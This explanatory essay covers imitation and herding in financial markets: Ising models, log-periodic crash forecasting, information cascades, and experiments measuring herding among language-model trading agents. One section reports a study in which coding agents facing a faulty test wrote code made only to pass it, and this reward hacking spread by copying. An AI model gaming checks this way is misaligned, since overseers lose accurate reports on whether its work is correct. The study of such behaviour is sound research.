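Michard and Bouchaud, in *Theory of collective opinion shifts*, looked for a way to detect imitation without knowing people's leanings. Suppose a steadily changing outside influence gradually shifts a population from one choice to the other. The speed of the shift rises to a peak and then falls. Without imitation, a peak half as wide should be twice as high, because the same total change must happen in less time. Near the critical point, the peak is narrower but contains a smaller share of the total change. Its height should then scale as its width to the power −2/3,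 so a peak half as wide is only about 1.6 times as high.

They measured these peaks in three kinds of data and fitted the exponent:

| Data | Fitted exponent |
|---|---|
| Falling birth rates in European countries, 1950–2000 | −0.71 ± 0.11 |
| Spread of mobile phones in five European countries, 1994–2003 | −0.62 ± 0.07 |
| The end of applause at concerts in Paris, 17 recordings | −0.64 ± 0.07 |
| Prediction with strong imitation | −0.67 |
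| Prediction without imitation | −1 |

A fourth data set, on crime in US states, was inconclusive because the states all changed in much the same way. The applause data come closest to a controlled experiment, since two audiences of about 1,000 people heard performances in the same hall. In two of the recordings, the applause stopped abruptly, within about a second, as the model predicts when imitation is above the critical point.

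All three exponents are clearly closer to −2/3 than to −1, which is reasonable evidence that people copied each other. But the mobile phone data covered only five countries, and Michard and Bouchaud concede that no single example is particularly impressive because the data are noisy. They also compared imitation with only one alternative, and none of the decisions they studied involved trading. A wave of selling makes an asset cheaper, which may draw in buyers, whereas clapping doesn't become more attractive when someone else stops.

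### A cluster that acts and a population that tips

In the Cont-Bouchaud model, a crash occurs when a large cluster of traders happens to sell. The rest of the market doesn't react, and the crash has no effect on later trading. An Ising-type model has no fixed groups. A crash occurs when the whole population moves from one stable state to another, usually in the direction set by the news, and traders then stay pessimistic until something pushes them back.

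This persistence creates a problem for Murota and Inoue's price rule. They set each period's price change equal to m, so a market that has tipped to 99% selling keeps falling at nearly full speed. It may make more sense to read +1 and −1 as wanting or not wanting to hold the asset. Traders then place orders only when they change their minds, so excess demand depends on the size of the avalanche.

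The two models describe traders differently, but their mathematics is similar. An avalanche in which each switch causes n others has the same average size, 1/(1 − n), as the group of a typical trader with n links. When there is no news and β is below 1, the standard deviation of excess demand among N active traders is √(N/(1 − β)), which is the Cont-Bouchaud formula with β in place of c.

However, the models differ sharply in whether they produce fat tails. When everyone responds to the average opinion and β stays fixed below 1, excess demand in a large market still follows a bell curve, though a wider one. At β = 1 its excess kurtosis is negative, at about −0.8. The basic Ising model therefore can't explain fat-tailed returns unless β or h changes over time, or traders have fixed leanings that produce avalanches. Bouchaud finds the resemblance between avalanches and market returns tantalizing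 but admits that no convincing argument makes it precise.

### Are human markets near the critical point?

Some physicists think that real markets stay close to a critical point, partly because large price moves often have no obvious cause. Brée and Joseph (2013), in *Testing for financial crashes using the Log Periodic Power Law model*, cite research finding that most of the 50 largest daily falls in share prices between 1946 and 1987 did not coincide with important news. This suggests that something inside the market amplifies small disturbances. It could be imitation, but it could equally be automatic selling or a single large order.

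A more direct argument comes from statistical models in which each market event, such as a price change, triggers a certain number of later events. Bouchaud (2026) reports in *Non-Equilibrium Economics* that estimates of this number are consistently close to one, which would mean that most activity is a reaction to earlier activity. But these estimates include reactions to the price as well as to other traders, so they don't measure β. Events that cluster in time because of an unobserved outside cause can also look as if they triggered one another.

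Even if the estimates are right, they don't explain why a market would stay near the critical value. The proposed explanation is self-organized criticality, in which the system's own behaviour drives it to the critical point. Sand falling slowly on a pile makes the slope steeper until slides of all sizes keep it at a critical angle. *The Self-Organized Criticality Paradigm in Economics & Finance* (2024) applies this idea to markets, where contagion would create large but short-lived coalitions of traders. Bouchaud's best-developed financial example concerns dealers who quote prices. Competition reduces their profit margins until a small rise in volatility makes them withdraw, which raises volatility further. This could plausibly make markets fragile, but it works by reducing the supply of waiting orders and doesn't require traders to imitate each other. Bouchaud himself writes that there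 is "no smoking gun" for this family of models.

### The dispute over warning signs

If imitation brings markets to a critical point before they crash, the approach might be detectable. Suppose that, in the Ising equation, traders respond each period to the previous period's average opinion. A small disturbance is then multiplied by β each period, so it takes about 7 periods to halve at β = 0.9 and 69 at β = 0.99. A market approaching the critical point should therefore fluctuate more and recover more slowly.

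The physicist Didier Sornette and his colleagues proposed a much more specific sign. In the model by Johansen and colleagues, traders imitate their neighbours in a network. The strength of imitation slowly rises towards its critical value, and the chance of a crash rises with it. Rational investors know this, so they hold the asset only if they expect a higher return. If a crash would wipe out 20% of the price and has a 1% chance of happening on a given day, the price has to rise by 0.2% on each day without a crash. As a crash becomes more likely, the price climbs faster.

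In a network with a particular hierarchical structure, the rise also has oscillations that speed up as the critical date approaches. The time between peaks shrinks by a constant ratio, for example from 16 months to 8, 4 and 2. These oscillations are called log-periodic because they are regular when plotted against the logarithm of the time remaining. An analyst who finds them in a price chart can work out the date when they would become infinitely fast. A crash is most likely on that date, but it can come earlier or not at all.

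In *Critical Market Crashes*, Sornette calls these patterns "robust and universal signatures" of an approaching crash. Johansen and colleagues found them before the Wall Street crashes of 1929, 1962 and 1987 and the Hong Kong crash of 1997. They also argue that the largest crashes need a special explanation. An exponential curve fitted to falls in the Dow Jones index between 1900 and 1994 implies a fall of 23.6% or more about once in 180 centuries, yet three happened in that period. However, this estimate depends on the choice of an exponential curve, which makes extreme falls very rare, and one of the three falls followed the outbreak of the First World War.

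The link from imitation to oscillations is weak. Johansen and colleagues assume that the chance of a crash grows the same way as the market's sensitivity to small pushes. For traders on a square grid, this sensitivity grows with an exponent of 7/4, but their price formula only works if the exponent for crash risk is below 1. So the formula doesn't follow from the grid model, even without the oscillations. *Market Crashes as Critical Phenomena?* (2017) calls the step that introduces the oscillations phenomenological, and *Origin of Crashes in 3 US stock markets*, by one of Sornette's co-authors, acknowledges that a rigorous derivation is still missing.

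The forecasting record is also mixed. Laloux, Potters and colleagues report in *Are Financial Crashes Predictable?* that a log-periodic analysis predicted a crash in Japanese government bonds for the end of May 1995. Their fund bought $1 million of options that would pay off in a crash, but the crash did not come. A later forecast of the October 1997 market fall was correct. That fall was the fifth in a series of lows in the US stock market, separated by 403, 182, 97 and 44 days. But the same pattern implied another low about 20 days later, which never appeared. One success and one failure prove very little either way. Laloux and colleagues also object to fitting seven parameters to noisy prices before a handful of crashes.

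Brée and Joseph tested the formula on Hong Kong's Hang Seng index from 1970 to 2008. They counted 11 crashes, and the fitted parameters fell within the ranges that supporters had given as typical for only seven of them. The theory requires the expected price to rise throughout a bubble, because a crash can't have a negative probability, but they found that the curve sometimes went down in 18 of 30 published fits. When other researchers ruled out such curves and examined the Dow Jones index, the method gave a warning in only 65 of the 229 periods that preceded a crash by less than a year. However, Brée and Joseph note that the formula could have predicted the fall in the Hang Seng that began in 2007.

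A close fit is almost worthless as evidence. In *When Is Log-Periodic Power-Law Analysis Useful for Predicting Network Collapse?*, Jeevanige, Ashrafi and Sudharshan (2026) fitted the formula to simulated data from communication networks. It explained more than 99% of the variation even in smooth curves that contained no oscillations. When the oscillations were real, the method found the critical date very accurately, but it gave no useful warning of 12 simulated failures caused by overload. The simpler sign, fluctuations that grow larger and fade more slowly, preceded three of the 12. The researchers propose a stricter test that requires at least three full oscillations and statistical evidence that they improve the fit. This test raised no false alarms on five kinds of data without oscillations.

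The method still has supporters. *Diagnosis and Prediction of Tipping Points in Financial Markets* (2010) reports highly significant out-of-sample predictions, and *Universal Dynamics of Financial Bubbles in Isolated Markets* (2025) still credits the method with predictive power when carefully calibrated. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) more cautiously treats the formula as a measure of crash risk that can't predict the date of a crash. This interpretation is closer to the original theory, but it makes the theory harder to refute because it also allows a bubble to end without a crash.

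On balance, the evidence for log-periodic warning signs is weak. This is only weak evidence against imitation itself, because the oscillations also require a special network and a steady rise in β. An Ising market can also crash without approaching the critical point in this way. Bouchaud gives the example of a restaurant that people visit partly because it is popular. The owner can keep raising the price without losing customers, until one further increase empties the restaurant without warning.

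## Imitation and common response: two reasons why AI agents agree

Trading records alone rarely show whether traders copied one another or reacted alike to the same news. This is easier to determine with AI agents, because a researcher can control everything an agent sees and rerun the agent with one detail changed.

### Two markets with the same record

An agent is imitating if changing other agents' choices, while keeping everything else it sees the same, would change its own choice. In a common response, its choice would stay the same. An agent's own explanation isn't enough to tell which happened, because language models can leave out the real cause of a choice.

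The Ising equation, m = tanh(βm + h), shows how imitation and common response can produce the same trading record. Suppose the agents in one market ignore each other (β = 0) but all read a report that pushes them towards buying (h = 1). Then m = tanh(1), or about 0.76, so 88% of them buy. In a second market there is no news (h = 0), but the agents imitate each other with β = 1.31. If this market starts on the buying side, it also settles at about m = 0.76. With 10,000 agents trading one share each, excess demand is about 7,600 shares in both markets.

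The two markets react very differently when something changes:

| Change | Share buying with common response | Share buying with imitation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 88% |
| Hide other agents' choices | 88% | 50% |
| Show every agent a false list in which 88% are selling | 88% | 12% |
| Add slightly bad news (−0.1 to h) | 86% | 79% |
| Add worse news (−0.2 to h) | 83% | 6% |

The market with common response has no critical point. Its average opinion is tanh(h), a smooth curve, so a small change in the news never has a large effect. Most agents sell only if they read the news as clearly negative. The news doesn't have to be important or even true, since a shared misreading has the same effect. The imitating market, by contrast, withstands mildly bad news but collapses when h falls below about −0.11.

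Common response can also keep agents' choices correlated over long periods. If the report is equally likely to be good (h = 1) or bad (h = −1) each day, any two agents in the first market make the same choice on 79% of days. The correlation between their choices is 0.76², or 0.58, even though neither has any information about the other.

Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, found correlation of this kind in a small pilot with 11 language-model agents. The agents played the Minority Game, in which players simultaneously pick one of two sides and the less crowded side wins. They knew which sides had won recent rounds but couldn't see the others' current choices. Agents on the stronger of two models still tended to pick the same side, and when they made up six of the 11 players, they did worse than agents on the weaker model. A simple shared rule that ignored the crowd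 reproduced both results. The researchers also gave each agent a private random number that it could use to vary its choices, but few choices followed the number, and the stronger model did not regain its advantage.

### Four ways to tell them apart

The most direct test is to hide other agents' choices and see whether agreement falls. But a model may change its answer simply because someone asks it again, so *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) includes a control in which the model reconsiders its estimate without seeing any messages from others. Only changes larger than those in the control count as influence.

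A second test replaces the real choices with false ones. In *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, Yang (2026) changed the opinion that an agent's neighbour appeared to hold, on a scale from 0 to 100, and measured how far the agent's own answer moved. For each 10-point change in that opinion, the answer moved by 1.5 points with Claude Opus 4.8 and by 4.3 points with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Three other models fell in between. But an impersonal number in the prompt had nearly the same effect, so the agents apparently imitated their neighbours because they treated the opinion as evidence, not because it came from a peer.

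Yang also varied the starting opinions of whole groups. Groups that start with different opinions should end with different opinions if agents average one another's views, but should end close together if a shared belief takes over. On debatable topics such as remote work and nuclear power, groups of all four models tested ended near their starting average. On the claim that the Earth is flat, groups of Claude or GPT-5.5 agents ended about 46 points below their starting average. The same model can therefore average opinions on one question and fall back on a shared belief on another. Whether a stock is worth buying is usually debatable, which suggests that trading agents would be open to influence if they could see one another's views.

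Researchers can also swap the names of the options. The majority moves with the name if agents prefer a certain word, but stays with the option most of them already support if they follow one another. This test reveals a shared preference for wording, but it can't detect a shared reading of the news, because swapping the names wouldn't change that reading.

The remaining test is to change the news or h. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) changes h directly by raising the probability that the model outputs one of the two options, and separately varies the randomness of the model's answers. In a trading experiment, a researcher could give agents different reports or make a report gradually worse. Gradual change is more informative because it would expose the sudden switch that strong imitation produces. But such a switch wouldn't by itself prove imitation, since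 agents running on the same model might share a threshold at which they start to treat a report as bad.

### Following the majority on a neutral choice

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025), in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, tried to measure imitation with no field. Each agent had to support one of two meaningless options, k or z. Its prompt listed its "friends" under random names, with the option each currently supported. Agents chose again one at a time, with no memory of earlier rounds or reminder of their own last choice. The researchers also swapped the two letters at random to cancel any preference for one of them.

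If m is the average opinion in the group, the probability that an agent supported the first option was close to

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

This is the Ising rule with h = 0. It fitted nine of the ten models. The exception was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which sometimes went against small majorities. If 60% of the list supports k, an agent with β = 1.7 chooses k with probability 66%, and an agent with β = 3.5 chooses it with probability 80%.

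More capable models had a higher β. In groups of 50, agents on GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached unanimity in all 20 simulations, while agents on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. For most models β fell as the group grew, so the researchers defined a critical group size. Groups smaller than this soon become unanimous, but in larger groups the expected time to reach unanimity grows exponentially with the number of agents. The critical size was about 30 for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet hadn't reached its critical size at 1,000 agents, the largest group in the study.

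A group of 100 GPT-4o agents may still herd even if it is above the critical size, because that size is a threshold for complete unanimity. It is the group size at which β drops to half the natural logarithm of the number of agents. For a group of 30, the threshold is β = 1.7, and the Ising equation then puts about 96% of agents on one side. For a group of 80, it is β = 2.2, with almost 99% on one side. A crash requires far less agreement, so the more relevant threshold for a market is β = 1, above which a majority can sustain itself without any news.

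### Why imitation weakened in large groups

A model might follow the majority less in a large group because it loses count. De Marzo and colleagues checked this by showing models a sequence of letters and asking which was more common. When the two letters were nearly balanced, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 84% of the time with 51 letters and 80% with 501. Models that were much better at imitating the majority counted about as well, so the researchers concluded that the decline in imitation had to do with the social nature of the task.

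Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, repeated the experiment with six models and reached a different conclusion. A majority of 75% had the same effect at any group size, but GPT-4o and some other models responded less to weak majorities as the list grew. When Itkin added the totals for k and z to the prompt, GPT-4o's β stopped falling with group size. Itkin therefore attributes the size limit to how well a model can detect a weak majority in a long list.

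Another of Itkin's checks complicates this explanation. When GPT-4o was asked only which option was more common, it did equally well at every group size, much as in the earlier counting test. So it apparently can read a long list but doesn't reliably do so when asked for its own choice. Supplying the totals solves the problem either way.

The size limit also seems to be disappearing. DeepSeek's β stayed near 1.9 however long the list was, and Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 always followed even weak majorities, so Itkin found no critical size for any of them. For GPT-4o, Itkin estimates the critical size at about 900 agents, much higher than the earlier figure of 80, partly because Itkin defines it as the point where β falls to 1.

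An agent in a market would rarely need to count names in a list, because a price change or a published ratio of buyers to sellers already summarises what everyone is doing. If Itkin is right that totals remove the limit, a large market's size wouldn't protect it.

### When agents already prefer one answer

In *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, De Nobili (2026) found almost the opposite of strong imitation. Each agent on a square grid saw the current answers of its four nearest neighbours and was then asked which state it would like to have, yes or no. All agents in a run used the same small open model, which was Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4-mini or Mistral 7B.

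De Nobili separated the two causes by recording how often agents said yes for each possible combination of their neighbours' answers. The pull towards yes is h + Jk, where k is the number of neighbours saying yes minus the number saying no, and J is the influence of a single neighbour. A regression gives h from how agents answer when their neighbours are evenly split, and J from how much the answers change with k.

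For all three models, the agent's own bias, h, was much larger than the influence of each neighbour, J. At the lowest randomness setting, Llama had h ≈ 2.8 and J ≈ 0.35. Even if all four neighbours said no, the net pull towards yes would be 2.8 − 4 × 0.35 = 1.4, and the agent would say yes about 94% of the time. Phi-4-mini was also strongly biased at low randomness, and its neighbours had practically no influence at any setting.

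De Nobili found a gradual crossover as randomness fell, in which each agent's preference for one word became stronger and agreement rose with it. In an Ising model without a field, reducing the randomness instead leads to a phase transition at a critical point. When De Nobili swapped yes and no throughout the experiment, the majority in the Llama and Phi-4-mini groups still chose the same word.

The Phi-4-mini results also show that the usual signs of a critical point can be misleading. Fluctuations in the average opinion peaked at a certain level of randomness, and the peak grew with grid size at almost exactly the rate the Ising model predicts. Because neighbours had hardly any influence, De Nobili considers the match a coincidence. A physicist who saw only the fluctuations could easily have reported a phase transition caused by imitation.

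De Nobili says that Llama's bias outweighed influence by a factor of about eight, but that figure compares the bias with only one neighbour. Four neighbours who agree have a combined pull of 1.4, half as strong as the bias. Llama's J was also not far below 0.44, the critical value for a square grid. These agents were capable of some imitation, but a strong preference for one word mostly hid it.

Several differences could explain why the two experiments disagree:

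- **Labels.** "Yes" and "no" have meanings, while k and z don't. When De Marzo and colleagues tried yes and no as labels, models preferred yes so strongly that swapping the names no longer cancelled the bias.
- **Model size.** De Nobili's models have between 4 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which makes them far smaller than GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus.
- **What agents see.** A De Nobili agent saw four neighbours, while the agents choosing between k and z saw the whole group. Yang found that five neighbours together moved Claude and GPT agents about three times as far as one neighbour did.

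No experiment has varied each of these in turn. The evidence is most direct for the labels, because De Marzo and colleagues changed only the labels and a large bias appeared. In trading, "buy" and "sell" are not neutral words either. If many agents answer yes or no to "Should I sell?", a preference for yes could make them agree before they have looked at the market.

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) measured imitation and bias together by testing nine models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions, from pizza or pasta to gun control. The relative strength of the two forces depended on the model and the question. Agents could get stuck with a majority for the opinion that their model disfavoured on more than 60% of the pairs with Gemma 3 27B, and on about 30% with GPT-5 Mini.

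The researchers then added 35 agents that never changed their opinion to a group of 50 Gemma agents. On one question, the group switched sides and stayed there after the 35 left, which is the hysteresis that the Ising equation predicts when imitation is strong and the field is weak. On renewable energy versus fossil fuels, even 225 such agents caused only a temporary change, because the model's preference for renewable energy was too strong.

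The results also help to reconcile the earlier experiments. Larger models tended to imitate more than smaller ones from the same family, and Llama 3.1 8B, which De Nobili also used, was among the weaker imitators. In three models tested with groups of 20 to 500 agents, β stayed about the same or rose slightly with group size, which again suggests that the decline was a feature of older models. The biases were positively correlated between most pairs of models, so agents on different models may still tend toward the same choices.

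### Copying other agents' conduct

Choosing between two letters has no consequences for an agent. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested agents on a task they could fail. Each agent had to write a program, but one of the tests was faulty, so correct code could not pass it. An agent could report the fault or break the rules by writing code specifically to pass that test. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, and only 7% of its agents cheated when working alone.

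Vaid found both imitation and common response among AI agents. When agents joined teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty, so they couldn't have been copying anyone. Vaid traced the cheating to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 agents working alone with this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record and without the sentence.

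Imitation also increased cheating. When Vaid added one accepted instance of cheating to the record, the share of agents that cheated rose from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. Only the record changed, so this is good evidence that the agents were responding to what another agent had done.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. By itself, this comparison would be weaker evidence of copying, because seeing honest neighbours fail also led some agents to cheat. But it shows that cheating can spread by copying well beyond the agents who see the original cheat. In teams where one member had cheated, 61 of 80 agents followed if nobody objected, but only 12 did after one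 warning from an honest agent, and 2 after two warnings.

The effect may not be as strong in trading. Vaid's agents had a practical reason to copy, because every honest solution failed and the record contained code that worked. A trader who copies a purchase doesn't find out as quickly whether it was a good idea. When the agents in the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 of them followed the rules. Models also differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 agents saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time.

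### Trading agents with and without peers

*Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms* (Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test much closer to real trading. Over seven trading days in October 2026, 200 agents from four model families each traded a simulated $100,000 account at live market prices. In each family, one group of ten agents worked in isolation, and four other groups of ten communicated through message boards or shared notes. Simulated orders don't move real prices, so the agents couldn't influence each other through the market.

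Every agent on Claude Opus 5.5 bought shares in the chipmaker TSMC, including all ten in the isolated group. Five of the isolated agents bought at the same price in the same second. If the researchers had studied only the communicating groups, the agents' agreement would have looked like a clear case of herding.

Communication seemed to matter in two of the four model families. The researchers measured the share of two agents' accounts held in the same investments, excluding a fund that tracks the S&P 500. For DeepSeek agents, this overlap averaged 14% in the isolated group and 30–40% in the communicating groups. For Grok agents, it was 8% in isolation and 20–44% on message boards. However, a Grok group that shared notes had an overlap of only 11%, and at least five of its members wrote that they wanted to avoid crowded stocks or wouldn't copy their peers. Seeing what others hold can therefore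 also lead agents to choose different investments. Each combination of model and form of communication had only one group, so chance events early in a group's history could explain some of these differences.

The order in which agents started each morning provided a cleaner test. It changed from day to day for reasons unrelated to the agents' behaviour, and it determined whether one agent could see another's latest post before trading. Seeing the post made an agent about 7 percentage points more likely to reuse a phrase of eight or more words from it. The estimated increase in its chance of making the same trade that morning was 2.4 points, with a 95% interval from −4.1 to 9.3, which is consistent with either no immediate effect on trades or a moderate one.

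Influence over several days was easier to see. One Opus agent posted a rule to sell half of its holdings in a semiconductor fund if the fund fell more than 2% behind the market while certain other sectors rose. Five other agents repeated the rule within 80 minutes, and eventually all ten adopted it. Once imitation had spread the rule, the agents could sell together as a common response to the same price movement, without watching one another. An investigator who examined only the day of such a sale would find no communication and could wrongly conclude that there had never been any.

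### Which trading agents could imitate each other

Agents can only imitate what they can observe, and that depends on the trading set-up:

| Set-up | What agents see of one another | Scope for imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Agents share messages or memory within one firm | Reasons, plans and positions | Direct |
| Agents of different owners read public posts or disclosed holdings | Some opinions and positions, often with a delay | Direct but limited |
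| Agents of different owners see anonymous orders and trades | The market's overall direction | Only of the market as a whole |
| Agents of different owners see only news and prices | The combined effect of all trades on the price | Only through the price |
| Agents decide on the basis of the same report before trading begins | Nothing | None |

Imitation is easiest within a single firm, where most of the evidence comes from. Ren and colleagues note that almost all studies of messages between trading agents cover one firm's system or a simulated market. The amount of money the firm controls would limit the effect of imitation on the wider market, unless many customers shared a message board or memory.

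AI agents can influence one another through public information, even without direct contact. Ren and colleagues cite research showing that language models copy analyst ratings included in their prompts. If a few other AI agents wrote those ratings, thousands of trading agents could imitate them while appearing to react independently to the news. Hiding the trading agents' orders wouldn't prevent this, because the influence would come through the ratings.

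Responses to anonymous orders and prices are harder to classify. In Yang's experiment, an impersonal number influenced agents about as much as a neighbour's opinion, so an agent may follow other sellers without knowing who they are. But an agent that sells because the price has fallen could be inferring that others know something, or just applying a stop-loss. A large, purely mechanical sale would prompt it to sell in both cases.

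The strength of imitation can differ between set-ups, so researchers also have to measure it in the one where the agents will trade. In Yang's experiments, DeepSeek agents moved furthest towards a single neighbour's number. But when six agents discussed a question in writing, the DeepSeek agents continued to differ, while Claude and GPT agents came to agree. Likewise, a β measured with lists of letters might not show how strongly agents would imitate each other in a market.

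Agents with different owners can hardly imitate each other directly if they see little beyond news and prices. If they run on the same base model, they could still sell together after the same report. The size of that sale would depend on how many of them interpreted the report the same way, not on a critical value of β.

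## Private information: what herding theory assumes and copies of one model lack

Ising-type models take the strength of imitation as given and don't explain why a sensible trader would imitate anyone. Economists explain imitation with private information, which is evidence about an asset's value that one trader has and others lack. Trades reveal some of this information, so following other traders is reasonable, but only because they know something. Economists had in mind human traders, who read different newspapers and talk to different friends. Copies of one language model that read the same news may have hardly any private information to reveal.

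### How a cascade starts

Abhijit Banerjee published a model of this kind in 1992. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch independently published another that year, in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. The second model can be illustrated with an asset that is equally likely to be worth 100 or nothing and whose price stays at 50. Each trader receives a private signal, good or bad, that is right 70% of the time. The signals are independent, so one trader's wrong signal doesn't make another's more likely. Traders act one at a time and see all earlier trades, but not the signals behind them.

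A good signal multiplies the odds that the asset is worth 100 by 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, and a bad signal divides them by the same number. The first trader follows their own signal. If the first trader buys, the second can infer that the first signal was good. The second trader then buys if their own signal is also good, and tosses a coin if it is bad, because the two signals cancel out.

Suppose the first two traders have both bought. The third trader knows that the first signal was good and that the second probably was, but the second trader may have had a bad signal and bought on a coin toss. Two buys in a row have a probability of 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595 if the asset is worth 100, and 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195 if it is worthless, so the odds are about 3.05 to 1 in favour of 100. If the third trader's own signal is bad, the odds fall to 1.3 to 1, a 57% chance that the asset is worth 100. That still justifies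 paying 50, so the third trader buys whether the signal is good or bad.

The fourth trader therefore learns nothing new from the third purchase, is in the same position as the third trader, and also buys, as does everyone after that. This is an information cascade, a sequence in which each person rationally ignores a private signal because earlier choices outweigh it. In Banerjee's version, traders choose from a continuous range of options, only one of which pays anything, so copying an earlier choice that might be exactly right is better than choosing something close to it.

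When each trader's private signal is right 70% of the time, a cascade has started after two traders 79% of the time and after four traders 96% of the time. The crowd ends up making the right choice only 75% of the time, according to a formula in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), which is hardly better than the 70% of a single trader acting alone. Even if a thousand traders join the cascade, their trades reveal only what the first few knew. If traders could see each other's signals as well as their trades, later traders would be almost certain of the true value.

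### Why a moving price usually prevents it

A fixed price is a reasonable assumption when modeling a farmer's decision whether to plant a new kind of corn, but not when modeling stock trades. In *Multidimensional Uncertainty and Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, Avery and Zemsky (1998) studied what happens when the price responds to trades. In their model, a market maker (a dealer who quotes the price) sets the price equal to the asset's expected value given all past trades.

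The first purchase now raises the price from 50 to 70, and the second raises it to 84. A third trader with a bad signal has evidence of two good signals and one bad one, so this trader values the asset at 70 and sells at 84. The same holds after any series of trades. The price already reflects everything past trades reveal, so a trader's own signal is the only new evidence. It always moves the trader's estimate above or below the price, so no cascade can start.

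Herding comes back if the market maker is unsure whether there is any news. Suppose there is news 15% of the time. When there is, 95% of traders receive a signal about it, and everyone else trades at random. The market maker then gives each trade a 14% chance of coming from an informed trader, and two purchases raise the price to only 58. But a trader who has received a signal knows that there is news, and so treats the earlier purchases as much stronger evidence. Even with a bad signal, this trader puts the value at 69 and buys.

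| Price rule | Price after two buys | Value to a third trader with a good signal | Value with a bad signal | Action on a bad signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price stays at 50 | 50 | 88 | 57 | Buy |
| Market maker knows there is news | 84 | 93 | 70 | Sell |
| Market maker is unsure | 58 | 92 | 69 | Buy |

This kind of herding is temporary, because the price keeps rising until private signals matter again. Avery and Zemsky also found that it need not distort the price, since the market discounts trades made while traders are herding. In their model, serious mispricing occurs only if market participants are also uncertain about how good the traders' information is. A similar problem arises when market participants don't know how many traders are copies of one model.

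### The Federal Reserve experiment

Hansen and Lee, two Federal Reserve economists, tested whether language models behave as this theory predicts (*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, 2026). They repeated an experiment that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had run with 32 professionals from financial institutions in London, replacing the professionals with 32 AI agents. They ran the experiment separately on four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro) and averaged the results.

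The experiment used the set-up just described, in which an asset was worth 0 or 100 and signals were right 70% of the time. In each trading period, every agent saw the price, the earlier trades and its own past reasoning, then stated what it would do if its signal was white (good) and if it was blue (bad). A computer picked one agent, drew its signal and carried out the order the agent had given for that colour. Because the agents answered for both colours, the researchers could see directly whether an agent would ignore its signal.

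In one version, everyone knew there was news, so traders always did best by following their private signals. In the other, the market maker thought news was unlikely, so traders sometimes did better by herding.

| Decision | Professionals, news certain | AI, news certain | Professionals, news uncertain | AI, news uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the signal | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
| Follow one signal, don't trade on the other | 20% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
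| Make the same trade on either signal | 19% | 9% | 12% | 0% |
| Don't trade on either signal | 12% | 0% | 16.5% | 0% |
| Trade against both signals | 3% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |

The AI agents never herded, even though herding would have been the more profitable choice in 37% of their decisions in the second version. When they made the same trade whichever signal they received, they always traded against the majority. Hansen and Lee conclude that AI traders might make bubbles less likely.

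The professionals seldom herded either, so the difference from people is smaller than it sounds. Hansen and Lee estimate that the professionals herded in about 5% of decisions when news was certain and 6% when it was not. Most of the gap between 51% and 97% comes from professionals who declined to trade on one or both signals.

The 97% is also weak evidence of good judgment. Most agents explained their choices by valuing the asset at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one, which ignores the trading history. An agent that reasons this way follows its signal whenever the price is between 30 and 70. In the version with uncertain news, the price leaves that range only when the numbers of buys and sells differ by six, compared with two when news is certain. This would explain why the agents did better in the version where the price barely moved. In one case, Claude 3.7 was willing to sell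 at 62 on a bad signal because it valued the asset at 30, when the correct value given the earlier trades was 83.

Agents did herd when the researchers told them in the prompt that herding was optimal at that moment. In the version with uncertain news, they herded in 47% of decisions, and their expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. Asking an agent only to act as a professional trader who maximises profits made little difference. A real firm couldn't tell its agents exactly when to herd, since nobody knows when herding is optimal in a real market. But it might train them on past profits, and they could learn to follow the crowd that way.

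Swapping the colors, so that red was the good signal and green the bad one, cut the share of decisions that followed the signal from 99% to 51%. Claude 3.5 got every decision backwards, and Llama 3 sometimes herded. Claude 3.7 was unaffected, so more capable models may not have this weakness. But Claude 3.5's failure shows how a shared error can make most agents trade in the wrong direction even when their signals are independent. If the asset was worth 100, about 70% of Claude 3.5 agents would receive a good signal, and all of those would want to sell.

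These results seem to contradict the experiments in which agents followed a majority between two meaningless letters, but those agents had no information of their own and nothing to calculate. Here they had a signal of known accuracy and a simple calculation that appeared to give the answer. The form of the social information probably matters too. An agent has to work out what a list of past trades implies, whereas an analyst rating is already a conclusion, and models do copy ratings. Ren and colleagues note that nobody has tested which behaviour dominates in live markets.

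The four models were released in 2024 and early 2025. Newer models are much better at mathematics and would probably work out what the trading history implies. If so, they would earn more in this experiment and also herd more.

### Ten agents with one reading

The main problem with applying these results to AI markets is that the experimenters supplied the agents' private information by having a computer draw a separate signal for each one. Copies of one model that read the same news feed have no such source of independent evidence, even if they phrase their analyses differently.

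In the experiment's version with uncertain news, every agent on three of the four models always planned to buy on white and sell on blue. Their orders differed only because the computer gave them different colours. This suggests that if they had all received the same colour, they would all have wanted to make the same trade. Agents that reliably follow their own signals protect the market from herding, but they will act together if the signal is common to all of them.

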